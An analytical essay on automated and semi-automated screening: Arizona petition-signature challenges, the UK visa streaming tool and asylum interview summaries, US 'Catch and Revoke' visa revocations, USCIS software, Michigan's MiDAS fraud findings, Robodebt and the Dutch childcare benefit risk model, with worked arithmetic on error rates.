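In 2026 a Signafide review helped keep a statewide measure off the ballot. The Protect Education Act, backed by Arizona's largest teachers' union and the campaign group Save Our Schools Arizona, would have limited the state's school vouchers to households earning $150,000 or less. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club sued to stop it. According to News From The States, they challenged more than 73,000 signatures over problems with the circulators or the information on their sheets.

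| Stage | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Filed in July | 421,451 |
| Left after the Secretary of State's review | 389,376 |
| Estimated valid, at a validity rate of about 75% | About 293,000 |
| Needed | 255,949 |
| Estimated valid after the court rulings | 243,834 |

The number filed comes from The Copper Courier's *Protect Education Act gathers 400,000 signatures*. The last figure is Langhofer's estimate, reported in KNAU's *Arizona Supreme Court nixes 2 school voucher ballot measures* (2026), which also reported that both sides said the measure had to fail under the court's method. His estimate leaves the petition about 12,000 signatures short, while Arizona Capitol Times' *Protect Education Act fails to qualify for November ballot* (2026) gives the gap as 10,000.

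Signafide flagged nearly 30,000 signatures as duplicates, and the court struck out 24,369 on that ground, or about 81%. Earlier evidence suggests that such flags can be more accurate. In 2024 the company supplied 1,800 alleged duplicates for a lawsuit against Proposition 140, an initiative to replace Arizona's party primaries. Herrera, Arellano and colleagues report in *Plaintiff/Appellant's Opening Brief* that a former county recorder, hired by the challengers, spent 20 hours reviewing these pairs and found only 26 that were not duplicates. The expert spent about 40 seconds on each pair and admitted to one further mistake. Even so, according to the brief, the campaign for Proposition 140 did not dispute the remaining pairs.

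The duplicates were the largest group of signatures that the court removed in 2026. If the court had removed only those, a validity rate of 75% would have left about 275,000 signatures, well above the minimum. Langhofer's estimate implies that the court removed roughly 40,000 others, many of them from circulators who had felony convictions, gave the wrong kind of address or ignored a subpoena.

In those cases the voter may have been eligible and may have signed correctly. One circulator gave a commercial mailbox instead of a home address, citing stalkers. In its *Decision Order* (2026), the Arizona Supreme Court noted that no evidence supported the claim and that the circulator had not applied for the address protection that state law offers. It let the trial court strike out the circulator's sheets. Arizona courts were more forgiving of such defects until 2017, when the legislature required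 "strict compliance" with the rules for citizen measures.

The court was more lenient on one point. The trial judge had thrown out whole sheets on which one person had written another's name or address. The justices found only isolated cases involving people who lived at the same address, and ordered the judge to strike only those lines.

### The double-counting objection

The campaign argued that the court had subtracted some duplicates twice. The counties had already rejected any duplicates they found in their 5% sample, which lowered the validity rate. The court then removed duplicates from the whole petition and applied the lowered rate to the remaining signatures.

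Suppose a petition has 1,000 signatures, of which 100 are repeats by people who had already signed. A fifth of the repeats and a fifth of the other signatures are invalid for another reason, such as an unregistered signer. The correct number of valid signatures is 900 × 0.8 = 720.

| | Officials find no repeats in the sample | Officials find every repeat in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | 80% | 72% |
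| Rate applied to all 1,000 signatures | 800 | 720 |
| Rate applied after an opponent strikes out 100 repeats | 720 | 648 |

If officials find every repeat signature, the sample alone produces the correct count, and the opponent's review wrongly removes 72 signatures from the campaign's total. If they find none, the count from the sample is 80 signatures too high, and the opponent's review corrects it.

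Arizona is much closer to the case in which officials find no duplicates. If the counties compare sampled signatures only with one another, they can spot a duplicate only when both copies are in the sample, which has a one in 400 chance of happening with a 5% sample. *Second Supplemental Brief of Plaintiff-Appellants* (Langhofer and Basile, 2022) gives figures for an earlier petition with 20,014 duplicates. About 50 should have shown up this way, and the counties found 76. In 2024 the counties accepted the 1,800 sampled signatures at issue in the lawsuit described above. Most of the earlier copies of those signatures were outside the sample.

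The 76 duplicates made up 0.4% of the 2022 sample. At the same rate in 2026, the Protect Education Act would have lost about 1,200 signatures, a tenth of its shortfall. The objection could have saved the measure only if the counties had compared each sampled signature with the whole petition.

The court did not make this calculation. It held that removing all but one signature from each set of duplicates leaves one, as the law requires, and that the validity rate is a proportion applied once. The campaign had asked the court to either credit an extra signature per set of duplicates or double the multiplier used in the projection. The justices said this would count signatures the legislature had ordered removed. They also faulted the campaign for not identifying any signature that had been subtracted twice.

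That demand was hard to meet at the trial. Arizona Capitol Times' *Protect Education Act ballot eligibility still uncertain after ruling* (2026) reported that Maricopa County, which has more than half of the state's population, had not finished its sample when the judge ruled. The judge accepted that a double count was "conceivable" but declined to rule on a hypothetical one. In 2022 a trial court had struck out all 20,014 duplicates and counted the 76 in the sample as valid again. The same correction would have been fairer in 2026, but too small to change the result.

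Proposition 140 had qualified because the state supreme court removed a different double count. Arizona's formula subtracts the signatures that counties reject in the sample, then applies a rate based on those same rejections. According to the court's opinion in *Smith v. Fontes*, published on FindLaw, this affected 6,616 signatures. The measure failed by 3,432 signatures with the subtraction and qualified by 1,619 without it. Because the extra subtraction raised the constitutional threshold from 15% to 15.2%, the court held that the state could not apply the formula to this measure. The 1,619-signature margin was smaller than the likely sampling error of about 2,500 signatures either way. In the 2026 case, the trial judge ordered the state to use the *Smith* method if the ordinary formula alone would defeat the measure, but the shortfall was too large for that to help.

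### When an opponent pays for the screen

A company working for a petition's opponent has no reason to look for valid signatures that officials wrongly rejected, so the campaign has to find them itself. In 2022 the campaign behind the earlier petition tried to restore about 1,627 signatures that the counties had rejected in the sample. Each one would have added about 15 signatures to the statewide estimate. The campaign sued on 22 August and lost on 25 August, after winning back 12. The judge found no credible evidence for the rest. The counties may have been right, or three days may have been too short to gather evidence.

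Signafide charges about $1.50 a signature, so a full review of the Protect Education Act petition would have cost around $600,000. Langhofer would not tell Arizona Agenda who paid or how much. The 2024 review of Proposition 140 cost about $1 million. The Protect Education Act review took 1,300 people and tens of thousands of hours. If it took 20,000 hours, reviewers spent three minutes on each signature, at least three times as long as the clerks in Cranston do.

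The challenged campaign then has days to respond. The *Answering Brief* (2024) from Make Elections Fair PAC, the committee behind Proposition 140, reports more than 295,000 challenged signatures and 23 objections. At Cranston's pace, checking those signatures once would take between 2,500 and 4,900 hours. The court had scheduled two days for the trial on signatures. In 2026 the trial judge ruled on 13 August, the supreme court ruled on 18 August, and the ballot had to go to the printer by 20 August.

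Delay does not always hurt the campaign, because the measure may go on the ballot while the dispute continues. In 2024 a court-appointed special master finished examining the duplicate signatures on 17 September, weeks after the printing deadline. Proposition 140 stayed on the ballot and voters rejected it. By contrast, people struck off the roll in West Bengal could not vote while they waited for a decision.

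Opponents may also contribute to the defects they later find. A school-choice group put $5.4 million behind a rival voucher initiative while the Protect Education Act was collecting signatures. Beth Lewis, who directs Save Our Schools Arizona, told Arizona Agenda that some voters signed the union-backed petition again because they feared they had signed the rival one by mistake. Langhofer put the duplicate rate at about 8%, against a typical 5%. Lewis called the tactic new, but two years earlier Signafide had flagged between 7% and 8% of the signatures on Proposition 140, so the rival petition may explain little of the excess.

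There are good reasons to search for invalid signatures. A person who signs twice is still one supporter, and a 5% sample misses almost all duplicates. Langhofer says that any campaign collecting hundreds of thousands of signatures will have many duplicates, even if no one is dishonest. Some signatures are also forged. News From The States' *13 allegations of candidate petition signature forgery forwarded for possible criminal charges* describes suspected forgeries from the 2024 elections, which no official had a duty to look for when the candidates filed. These reasons justify striking out duplicates and forgeries, but they are weaker grounds for discarding an eligible voter's signature because of the address a circulator wrote on the sheet.

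Price now limits how often opponents use such reviews, because people do most of the work. Checking a petition the size of Galán-Woods's would cost about $3,700 at Signafide's rate. Language models that read petitions better could make it cheap to challenge every candidate, including those who can't afford a lawyer. If the savings came from dropping the human checks, those candidates might face lawsuits like the ones in 2024.

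### E-Qual

Since 2012 Arizona candidates have been able to collect signatures through E-Qual, a state website. A voter logs in and signs, and the system immediately checks that the voter is eligible to sign for that candidate, so no one has to read handwriting or match names afterwards. Constantin Querard, a Republican consultant, told Page that "you really can't challenge an electronic signature". Most candidate signatures now come through the site.

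E-Qual still depends on the voter roll, so a registration error could stop someone from signing. But the voter would learn of it at once and could ask the county to correct the record. With a paper petition, the same error may surface months later in a lawsuit to which the signer is not a party.

Initiative campaigns cannot use E-Qual. In 2020, when the pandemic made it hard to collect signatures in person, some of them asked a federal judge for access and lost, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Lewis wants the legislature to open the system to them and says those in power do not want that. Langhofer calls the exclusion a policy choice. Without E-Qual, an initiative campaign in 2026 had to gather more than a quarter of a million valid signatures by hand. Ballotpedia's *Arizona courts block two conflicting school choice-related ballot measures* (2026) notes that the November ballot had no citizen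 initiatives.

Arizona averaged almost nine candidates for governor in the three elections before E-Qual and almost eight in the three after it. This gives little support to the argument by opponents of a similar website in Rhode Island that it would make getting on the ballot too easy.

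## Visa, asylum and citizenship applications

A wrong immigration decision can keep a person from ever getting the vote, whereas an Arizona voter whose petition signature a court strikes out can still vote in November. Permanent residents of the United States must become citizens before they can vote in federal elections. Britain lets Commonwealth citizens who live there lawfully vote for Parliament, so a residence visa can be enough for them. Immigrants who can't vote can still protest, publish and join a union, but they lose most of that if the government cancels their visa.

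Newsweek's *Green card holders' citizenship approvals collapse before midterms* (2026) compares American naturalisation figures for the same three months of three years.

| April to June | Applications approved | Applications pending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 218,720 | 462,974 |
| 2025 | 241,326 | 529,018 |
| 2026 | 57,697 | 742,138 |

At the San Jose office in California, approvals fell from 9,041 to 317 in a year. The National Partnership for New Americans, which represents naturalised immigrants, told the magazine that it saw a strategy to limit civic engagement. DHS replied that it had ended the "rubber-stamping" of the Biden years. Both explanations concern policy, and a policy change could account for the whole drop without any new software. The backlog grew by 213,000, so many of the missing approvals are probably applications that are still undecided. Those applicants, like the ones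 who were refused, could not vote in the midterms.

### The British visa streaming tool

Until August 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, sorted visa applications with a program called the streaming tool. The tool gave each application a colour-coded risk rating, based partly on the applicant's nationality. An officer who could see the rating then made the decision. According to HuffPost UK, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that people from a "secret list of suspect nationalities" were more likely to get a red rating, and that red applications got more scrutiny and were refused more often.

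JCWI went to court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. The charity's barristers argued that the tool discriminated by race and was also irrational because its past results influenced its later ones, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). A nationality on the list drew more refusals, and the Home Office then used those refusals to justify keeping it there.

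An invented example shows how this could happen even between two identical groups. Suppose 10,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 10% of each group don't qualify. One country's applications are rated green and the other's red. Officers look briefly at the green applications, catching half of the unqualified people and wrongly refusing 1% of the qualified ones. They study the red applications at length, expecting to find something wrong, and catch 90% of the unqualified people but wrongly refuse 5% of the qualified ones.

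| | Country rated red | Country rated green |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants refused | 900 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants refused | 450 | 90 |
| Refusal rate | 13.5% | 5.9% |

If the office lists every nationality with a refusal rate above 10%, the first country stays on the list and the second stays off it, year after year. A qualified applicant from the first country is five times as likely to be refused. The refusal rate depends on the officers' scrutiny as well as on the applicants, and the totals don't show how much each contributes. An office could separate the two effects by having officers examine a random sample of applications from every country in the same depth, without seeing a rating.

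On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office rejected the claim of discrimination, and because it agreed to stop using the tool before a hearing, no judge ruled on the list or the feedback loop. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the Home Office promised to redesign the process by 30 October, considering unconscious bias and the use of nationality in automatic scores, and to assess the new process's effects on equality and data protection. The Home Office has said little publicly about what replaced the tool.

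Applicants who didn't know about the rating couldn't contest it, so the remedy depended on an organisation with lawyers finding out. Suspending the tool helped future applicants but did not by itself help people whom officers had already refused. No published figure shows how much the tool raised refusal rates for the listed nationalities. The tool was a scoring program, but an office could start the same loop by giving a language model its past refusals as examples, because some models copied earlier outcomes in the experiment on retrieved cases described above.

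### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has since tried out a language model to help with asylum decisions, which are much more serious. An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more, which an official has to read before deciding whether the applicant may stay. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions by finding and summarising the government's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Neither tool recommends a decision.

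The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results of small trials in which some officials used an AI tool and others worked as usual.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 each time | 30 |
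| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Summaries saved officials 23 minutes, or 32% of the time they spent reviewing transcripts, so a review took roughly 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. The officials recorded these times themselves.

Before the trial began, technical specialists checked every summary and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went through the normal process. The officials therefore saw only summaries that had passed this check, and the time saved doesn't account for the specialists' work. Without the check, the people deciding claims would be given faulty summaries for about 900 of every 10,000 applicants.

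This also weakens the finding that the summaries neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of sampled decisions from each group. But even a review of all 429 logged cases would probably have missed a rise in faulty decisions from 10% to 15%, because the comparison group was so small. The trial was also too small to test for differences between most groups of applicants, though outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly. It therefore provides no usable estimate of the tool's effect on refusal rates.

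The results included survey answers from only 26 officials. Twenty said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and six were not fully confident in it. Eleven thought it contained the right amount of information. In interviews, no official felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact appeared, because the designers wanted to keep the trial simple. Suppose an applicant told the interviewer that police came to the house twice, but the summary mentions only one visit. If a relative's letter then mentions two, an official relying on the summary might conclude that the family had exaggerated, and doubt the rest of the account. With a page number beside the claim, the official could check it in a minute. Reading the whole transcript would also expose the error, but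 the tool saves time largely by letting officials read less of it.

Accounts of what happened after the trials conflict. The policy search tool is available to all asylum decision-makers, according to *Automating the hostile environment* by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. In an undated answer to a parliamentary question (Home Office, *Asylum*), the government said it had not yet put the summary tool into operational use. But EIN, an immigration law news service, reported on a legal opinion that described the Home Office as using both. In April 2026 an MP asked how the department was monitoring the early use of the two tools. Norris (2026), the responsible minister, answered in *Asylum* that decision-makers could not use the summary tool to decide a claim.

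According to the legal opinion, that assurance is incomplete because both tools write new text for the official to consider instead of just indexing the originals. The opinion could help applicants challenge refusals, but this is hard to do without knowing that the official used a summary, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* says the Home Office doesn't tell them. The Home Office refused Foxglove's request for the government's assessment of the summary tool's effects on equality, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. In June 2026, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* called for an independent investigation, an entry for each tool in the government's public register of algorithms, and remedies for affected applicants.

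No court ruling on either tool has been reported. Refused applicants can usually appeal, but appeal judges consider the evidence afresh, so they may overturn a wrong refusal without anyone discovering that a summary caused it.

### "Catch and Revoke"

The American case is the one in which software reportedly screened people for their political opinions. On 6 March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting an initiative called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas. According to the summary in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*, Axios also reported that officials would search student records, news stories and lawsuits filed by Jewish students.

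Court records confirm the name and the campaign, but they describe people, not AI, selecting campus protesters. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit brought by university teachers' associations, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) found that "Catch and Revoke" was the title of a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent on 28 February 2025. It told consular officers to monitor visa holders through law enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visas of those they caught misusing them. An updated cable in May reported that revocations had risen by 150% compared with the same weeks of 2024. That figure measures the policy's effect, but not how much any software contributed.

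The names of protesters came mostly from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of DHS, took analysts off other work to go through about 5,000 names. They wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. A senior DHS official could then send a referral letter to the State Department, where John Armstrong, its highest-ranking consular official, decided on visas or made a recommendation to Rubio. For two permanent residents, Yunseo Chung and Mahmoud Khalil, Armstrong relied only on the analysts' reports and the referral letters. Both letters mentioned a protest at which people had handed out leaflets written by Hamas, though nobody had evidence that Chung or Khalil had done so.

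The analysts discarded most of the names. Peter Hatch, who oversaw them, testified that investigators dropped leads when they found no ties to protests, according to First Amendment Watch. But this check confirmed only that a person had protested. Hatch's office had no definition of supporting a terrorist organisation, and Armstrong had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism. A language model given the same vague instructions would have had to supply its own definitions, as GPT-4 in effect did when it chose between fictional immigrants.

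UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government used AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The complaint cites the Axios report for this claim, so it isn't independent confirmation. The three unions also allege that members have deleted posts, given up leadership roles and stayed out of union elections for fear of losing their status. If so, the threat of screening has kept people from taking part even when they weren't flagged.

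It is also unclear how many students lost a visa over their opinions. *Developments following reactivations*, from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, out of more than 100,000 visas of all kinds. The department said that most of the student cases followed encounters with police over criminal activity, but it has not published the details needed to check this. A separate campaign ended the status of more than 1,200 students through automated changes to a federal database, and the government reversed course after lawsuits across the country. *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026), a law firm alert from Cozen O'Connor, presents this as harm caused by AI. AIP's account suggests that the cause was simple matches with a national crime database, which is closer to the record matching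 used on voter rolls.

#### The security argument and the courts

The government's main argument is that failing to exclude a dangerous person can get people killed. Armstrong told the Massachusetts court that getting such decisions wrong could lead to attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing or those of 11 September 2001. After the ruling, a State Department spokesman said the agency had no obligation to admit foreigners who incite violence or commit "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate" (Kreighbaum, 2025, *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*).

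This argument implies a low flagging threshold because it treats a missed case as enormously harmful. If missing one attacker were as bad as expelling 1,000 harmless students, expulsion would make sense whenever the chance that a student was an attacker exceeded about 0.1%. The argument would be strong for a screen that looked for signs of violence. But according to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), officials repeatedly acknowledged that the reports on the arrested students did not rely on violence or material support for terrorist groups. Attending a protest or writing an opinion piece is very weak evidence that someone will plant a bomb.

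Even a perfect classifier of pro-Palestinian posts would have selected people for speech that the courts held the Constitution protects. The Massachusetts court ruled in September 2025 that officials had deliberately set out to chill that speech. AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2* explains that in January 2026 the court limited the remedy to members of the organisations that had sued. Courts are to presume that immigration action against those members was retribution unless the government presents clear evidence otherwise.

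The California court went further on 28 August 2026, holding that the laws used to cancel visas and start deportations were unconstitutional when officials applied them to protected speech. Both sides had accepted the facts found in Massachusetts. But Judge Noël Wise did not order the government to stop, because only the Supreme Court could block the provision, according to NOTUS's *Judge Rules Rubio’s Efforts to Deport Students Violated Their Right* (2026). In July another federal judge had suspended a separate visa policy aimed at people who work on fact-checking, content moderation and misinformation, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* (2026).

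The union case is the most likely to establish what AI did. In March 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the unions had no standing to sue, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. No ruling on that request has been reported.

An individual student has fewer options, because federal law lets a court review a visa revocation only in a deportation case, and only if the revocation is the sole ground for removal. The student also has to know about the revocation to challenge it. Officials never told Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written an opinion piece about Gaza for a student newspaper, that they had revoked her visa. Immigration officers had asked for her to be told, according to testimony reported in GBH's *Boston federal court case on foreign students' free speech rights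 nears completion* (2025).

### Software in American citizenship processing

USCIS also checks the social media of people applying for green cards or citizenship. The unions' complaint, citing The New York Times, alleges that under guidance from March 2026, officers are to treat a history of anti-American views as "overwhelmingly negative" in green card cases. Permanent residence normally comes before naturalisation, so someone refused a green card usually cannot become a citizen and gain the right to vote.

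USCIS has publicly listed some of the AI it uses on applications. FedScoop's *Homeland Security updates AI inventory with multiple immigration-related use cases* reported in 2024 that the list included an evidence classifier and fraud detection tools. Cozen O'Connor describes the main tools in more detail.

| Tool | What it does | How it could hold up an eligible applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence classifier | Labels uploaded documents and determines which ones the officer sees first | The officer overlooks a mislabelled tax record and asks for it again |
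| Translation service | Produces English versions of foreign documents almost instantly | A minor fine in the original becomes a criminal conviction in English |
| Verification Match Model | Compares names, birth dates and identity numbers across government records | A second surname appears in one record but not the other |
| Fraud detection | Looks for anomalies and compares filings with one another | Two honest applicants use the same standard letter |

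In each case an officer makes the decision, but the software affects what the officer reads or how suspicious the file looks. Only the translation service closely resembles the chatbots tested in the laboratory. Cozen O'Connor says that the matching model works across SAVE and E-Verify, the system employers use to check workers. The DHS documents on voter queries describe a simple comparison of fields, so it isn't clear whether the model is used to check voter rolls.

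Cozen O'Connor blames AI for a rise in refusals and in requests for more evidence. Its lawyers report requests for documents that applicants had already submitted. A classifier that mislabels documents would lead to such requests, but so would an overworked officer, and the firm gives no data connecting the tools with the outcomes. Its examples of high refusal rates, including nearly 40% in one category of skilled worker visa, come from employment cases, not naturalisation. Immigration policy also became stricter over the same period. A fair test would compare refusals and repeat requests in similar cases from the same months, decided with and without the classifier. USCIS has published no such comparison and, according to the firm, no error rates for the classifier. USCIS does cite more than 24 million "page scrolls", but that figure measures how much officers use the tool, not how often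 it mislabels documents.

The official inventories also have a gap. American agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that this means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights. DHS listed 51 of its active uses as high-impact in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The rules presume another 46 to be high-impact, but officials decided they were not, mostly because the tools played a supporting role.

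An agency could say the same of almost any tool that prepares a file for an officer, including one that puts a vital document where the officer is unlikely to look. Even the high-impact label doesn't guarantee a remedy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records, before it set up a way to appeal the results.

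Citizenship applicants can answer a request for evidence, and after a refusal they have 30 days to ask for a hearing before another officer. If that fails, they can go to a federal court, which considers the case afresh. These steps can correct a mistake whether it came from software or a person. But USCIS has up to 180 days to schedule the hearing, so someone wrongly refused in June might not win until December, after the November election.

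## Welfare eligibility and fraud screening

Unlike a missed vote, a wrongly refused welfare payment can still reach the person later. Welfare mistakes also leave debts and refunds that courts and auditors can count years later, which makes welfare one of the best documented uses of automated flags. None of the systems described here was a language model. Michigan's applied fixed rules, Australia's averaged people's incomes, and two Dutch programs were trained classifiers.

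### How Michigan automated a fraud finding

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people had claimed and flagged any discrepancy. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2020) wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

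MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those who received paper letters had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the person had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person indicated that the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which the software had no means of judging.

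MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency thought the person had lied. The person had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. After that, the software demanded repayment and then took the person's tax refunds, and the agency could later take part of their wages. Employees could carry out most of these steps themselves, but the process did not require them to.

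Some of the harshness came from deliberate choices. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff avoided fraud findings because they seemed too punitive. It also suggested removing some of the answers that cleared people. But the firm wanted the form to explain the accusation and the possible penalty, and an examiner to review each decision the software recommended, though the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the software. The agency instead introduced a new form without the explanations and let MiDAS decide cases alone.

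Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, collected benefits in the first half of 2013 and chose to get email alerts. A former employer then reported that Cahoo had quit voluntarily. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to Cahoo's online account. Cahoo didn't answer. A year later the agency demanded repayment of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails and not reading its letters because the benefits had ended in 2013. This carelessness was hardly evidence that Cahoo had lied.

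### How many of the findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first review of cases that the software had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers upheld 1,462 of these fraud findings and overturned 20,965. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's later review of every unappealed finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

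| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software flag, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first review covered part of the 40,195, reviewers reversed only about 74% of the rest. The 85% figure therefore summarizes the software's record better than the 93% figure. Findings that went to an investigator were wrong about half as often. However, investigators may have received clearer cases, and staff could apply the same decision rules as the software.

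According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports 43,928 reversals. If more than half of those people were overpaid, and so was everyone whose fraud finding stood, at least 65% of the flags correctly identified an overpayment. But only 30% correctly identified fraud. MiDAS could identify overpayments fairly well from records, but it couldn't determine from them whether someone had committed fraud.

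Most people never contested the fraud finding. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a summary of state audits by the trade publication OPEN MINDS, reports that judges upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals and that poor notices kept people from appealing on time. People who appealed joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

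### Penalties and refunds

Cahoo's penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. State law set penalties at up to 400%, and the official in charge told the Associated Press (2017) that the agency could not lower them on its own. The money went into a penalty and interest fund that grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Money from wrong findings went into the same fund as money from correct ones, so its growth was easy to mistake for success.

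Corrections could take a long time even for someone who answered promptly, as in Grant Bauserman's case (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | The agency finds fraud and bills Bauserman $19,910 |
| June 2015 | The agency takes Bauserman's tax refund while a timely protest is still undecided |
| September 2015 | The agency declares its finding void, and later returns the money |
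| July 2022 | The Michigan Supreme Court allows a claim for damages |
| January 2024 | The trial court approves a $20 million settlement |

The refund came fairly quickly, but compensation for the harm took more than nine years. Payments were expected to go out in early 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the settlement, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, so the average payment is less than $6,700 before legal fees. A third plaintiff, Karl Williams, lost the right to sue because he did not file within six months of first losing money.

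The agency's review led to $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. Democrats in the state House objected that these did not cover late fees or court costs that families had run up. In a separate case, the state agreed to pay $55 million to workers from whom it had collected money before deciding whether their protests or appeals were valid, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer.

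Some of Michigan's false overpayments arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them over weeks when the person had earned nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did the same with a whole year's income. In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people then had to disprove the debt with payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those records itself. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source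 of mistaken Robodebt debts*, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford recalls warning about the method in 2017. The government kept using it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that it was neither accurate nor lawful as used.

### How the Dutch model chose parents

The Dutch government reimburses parents for part of their childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so honest parents can easily end up owing money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a fraud detection system treated those parents.

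From 2013, a "risk classification model" scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and it kept adjusting itself as it processed cases. Civil servants investigated the applications with high scores. The authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone, so a family could lose its childcare money before anyone had looked at the file.

The model used Dutch nationality as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. Yet the benefit was open to any parent who lived in the country legally and was working or studying, regardless of nationality. According to a Politico report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the risk profile also counted dual nationality and low income against applicants.

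The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The nationality input probably explains only part of that gap. Families from ethnic minorities more often had low incomes, so a model that counted low income as a risk would have selected more of them even without nationality data.

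### Repaying everything over a small mistake

The authority could demand the entire benefit back if a parent had left a signature off the childcare contract, or had paid their own share of the costs late or incompletely. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 a year could have had to repay the whole benefit for underpaying its share by €80.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
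| Share the government pays | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Amount underpaid by the parent | €80 | €80 |
| Amount the authority could reclaim | €11,520 | €3,996 |

The poorer family would owe 144 times the amount it had failed to pay, and nearly three times as much as the richer family for the same mistake.

A civil servant who reviewed a case could also label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. If a labelled parent owed more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments, so the authority used the €3,000 limit to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The low-income family in the example would have had to repay €11,520 at once. As in Michigan, a rule about the size of the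 debt replaced any inquiry into the person's intent.

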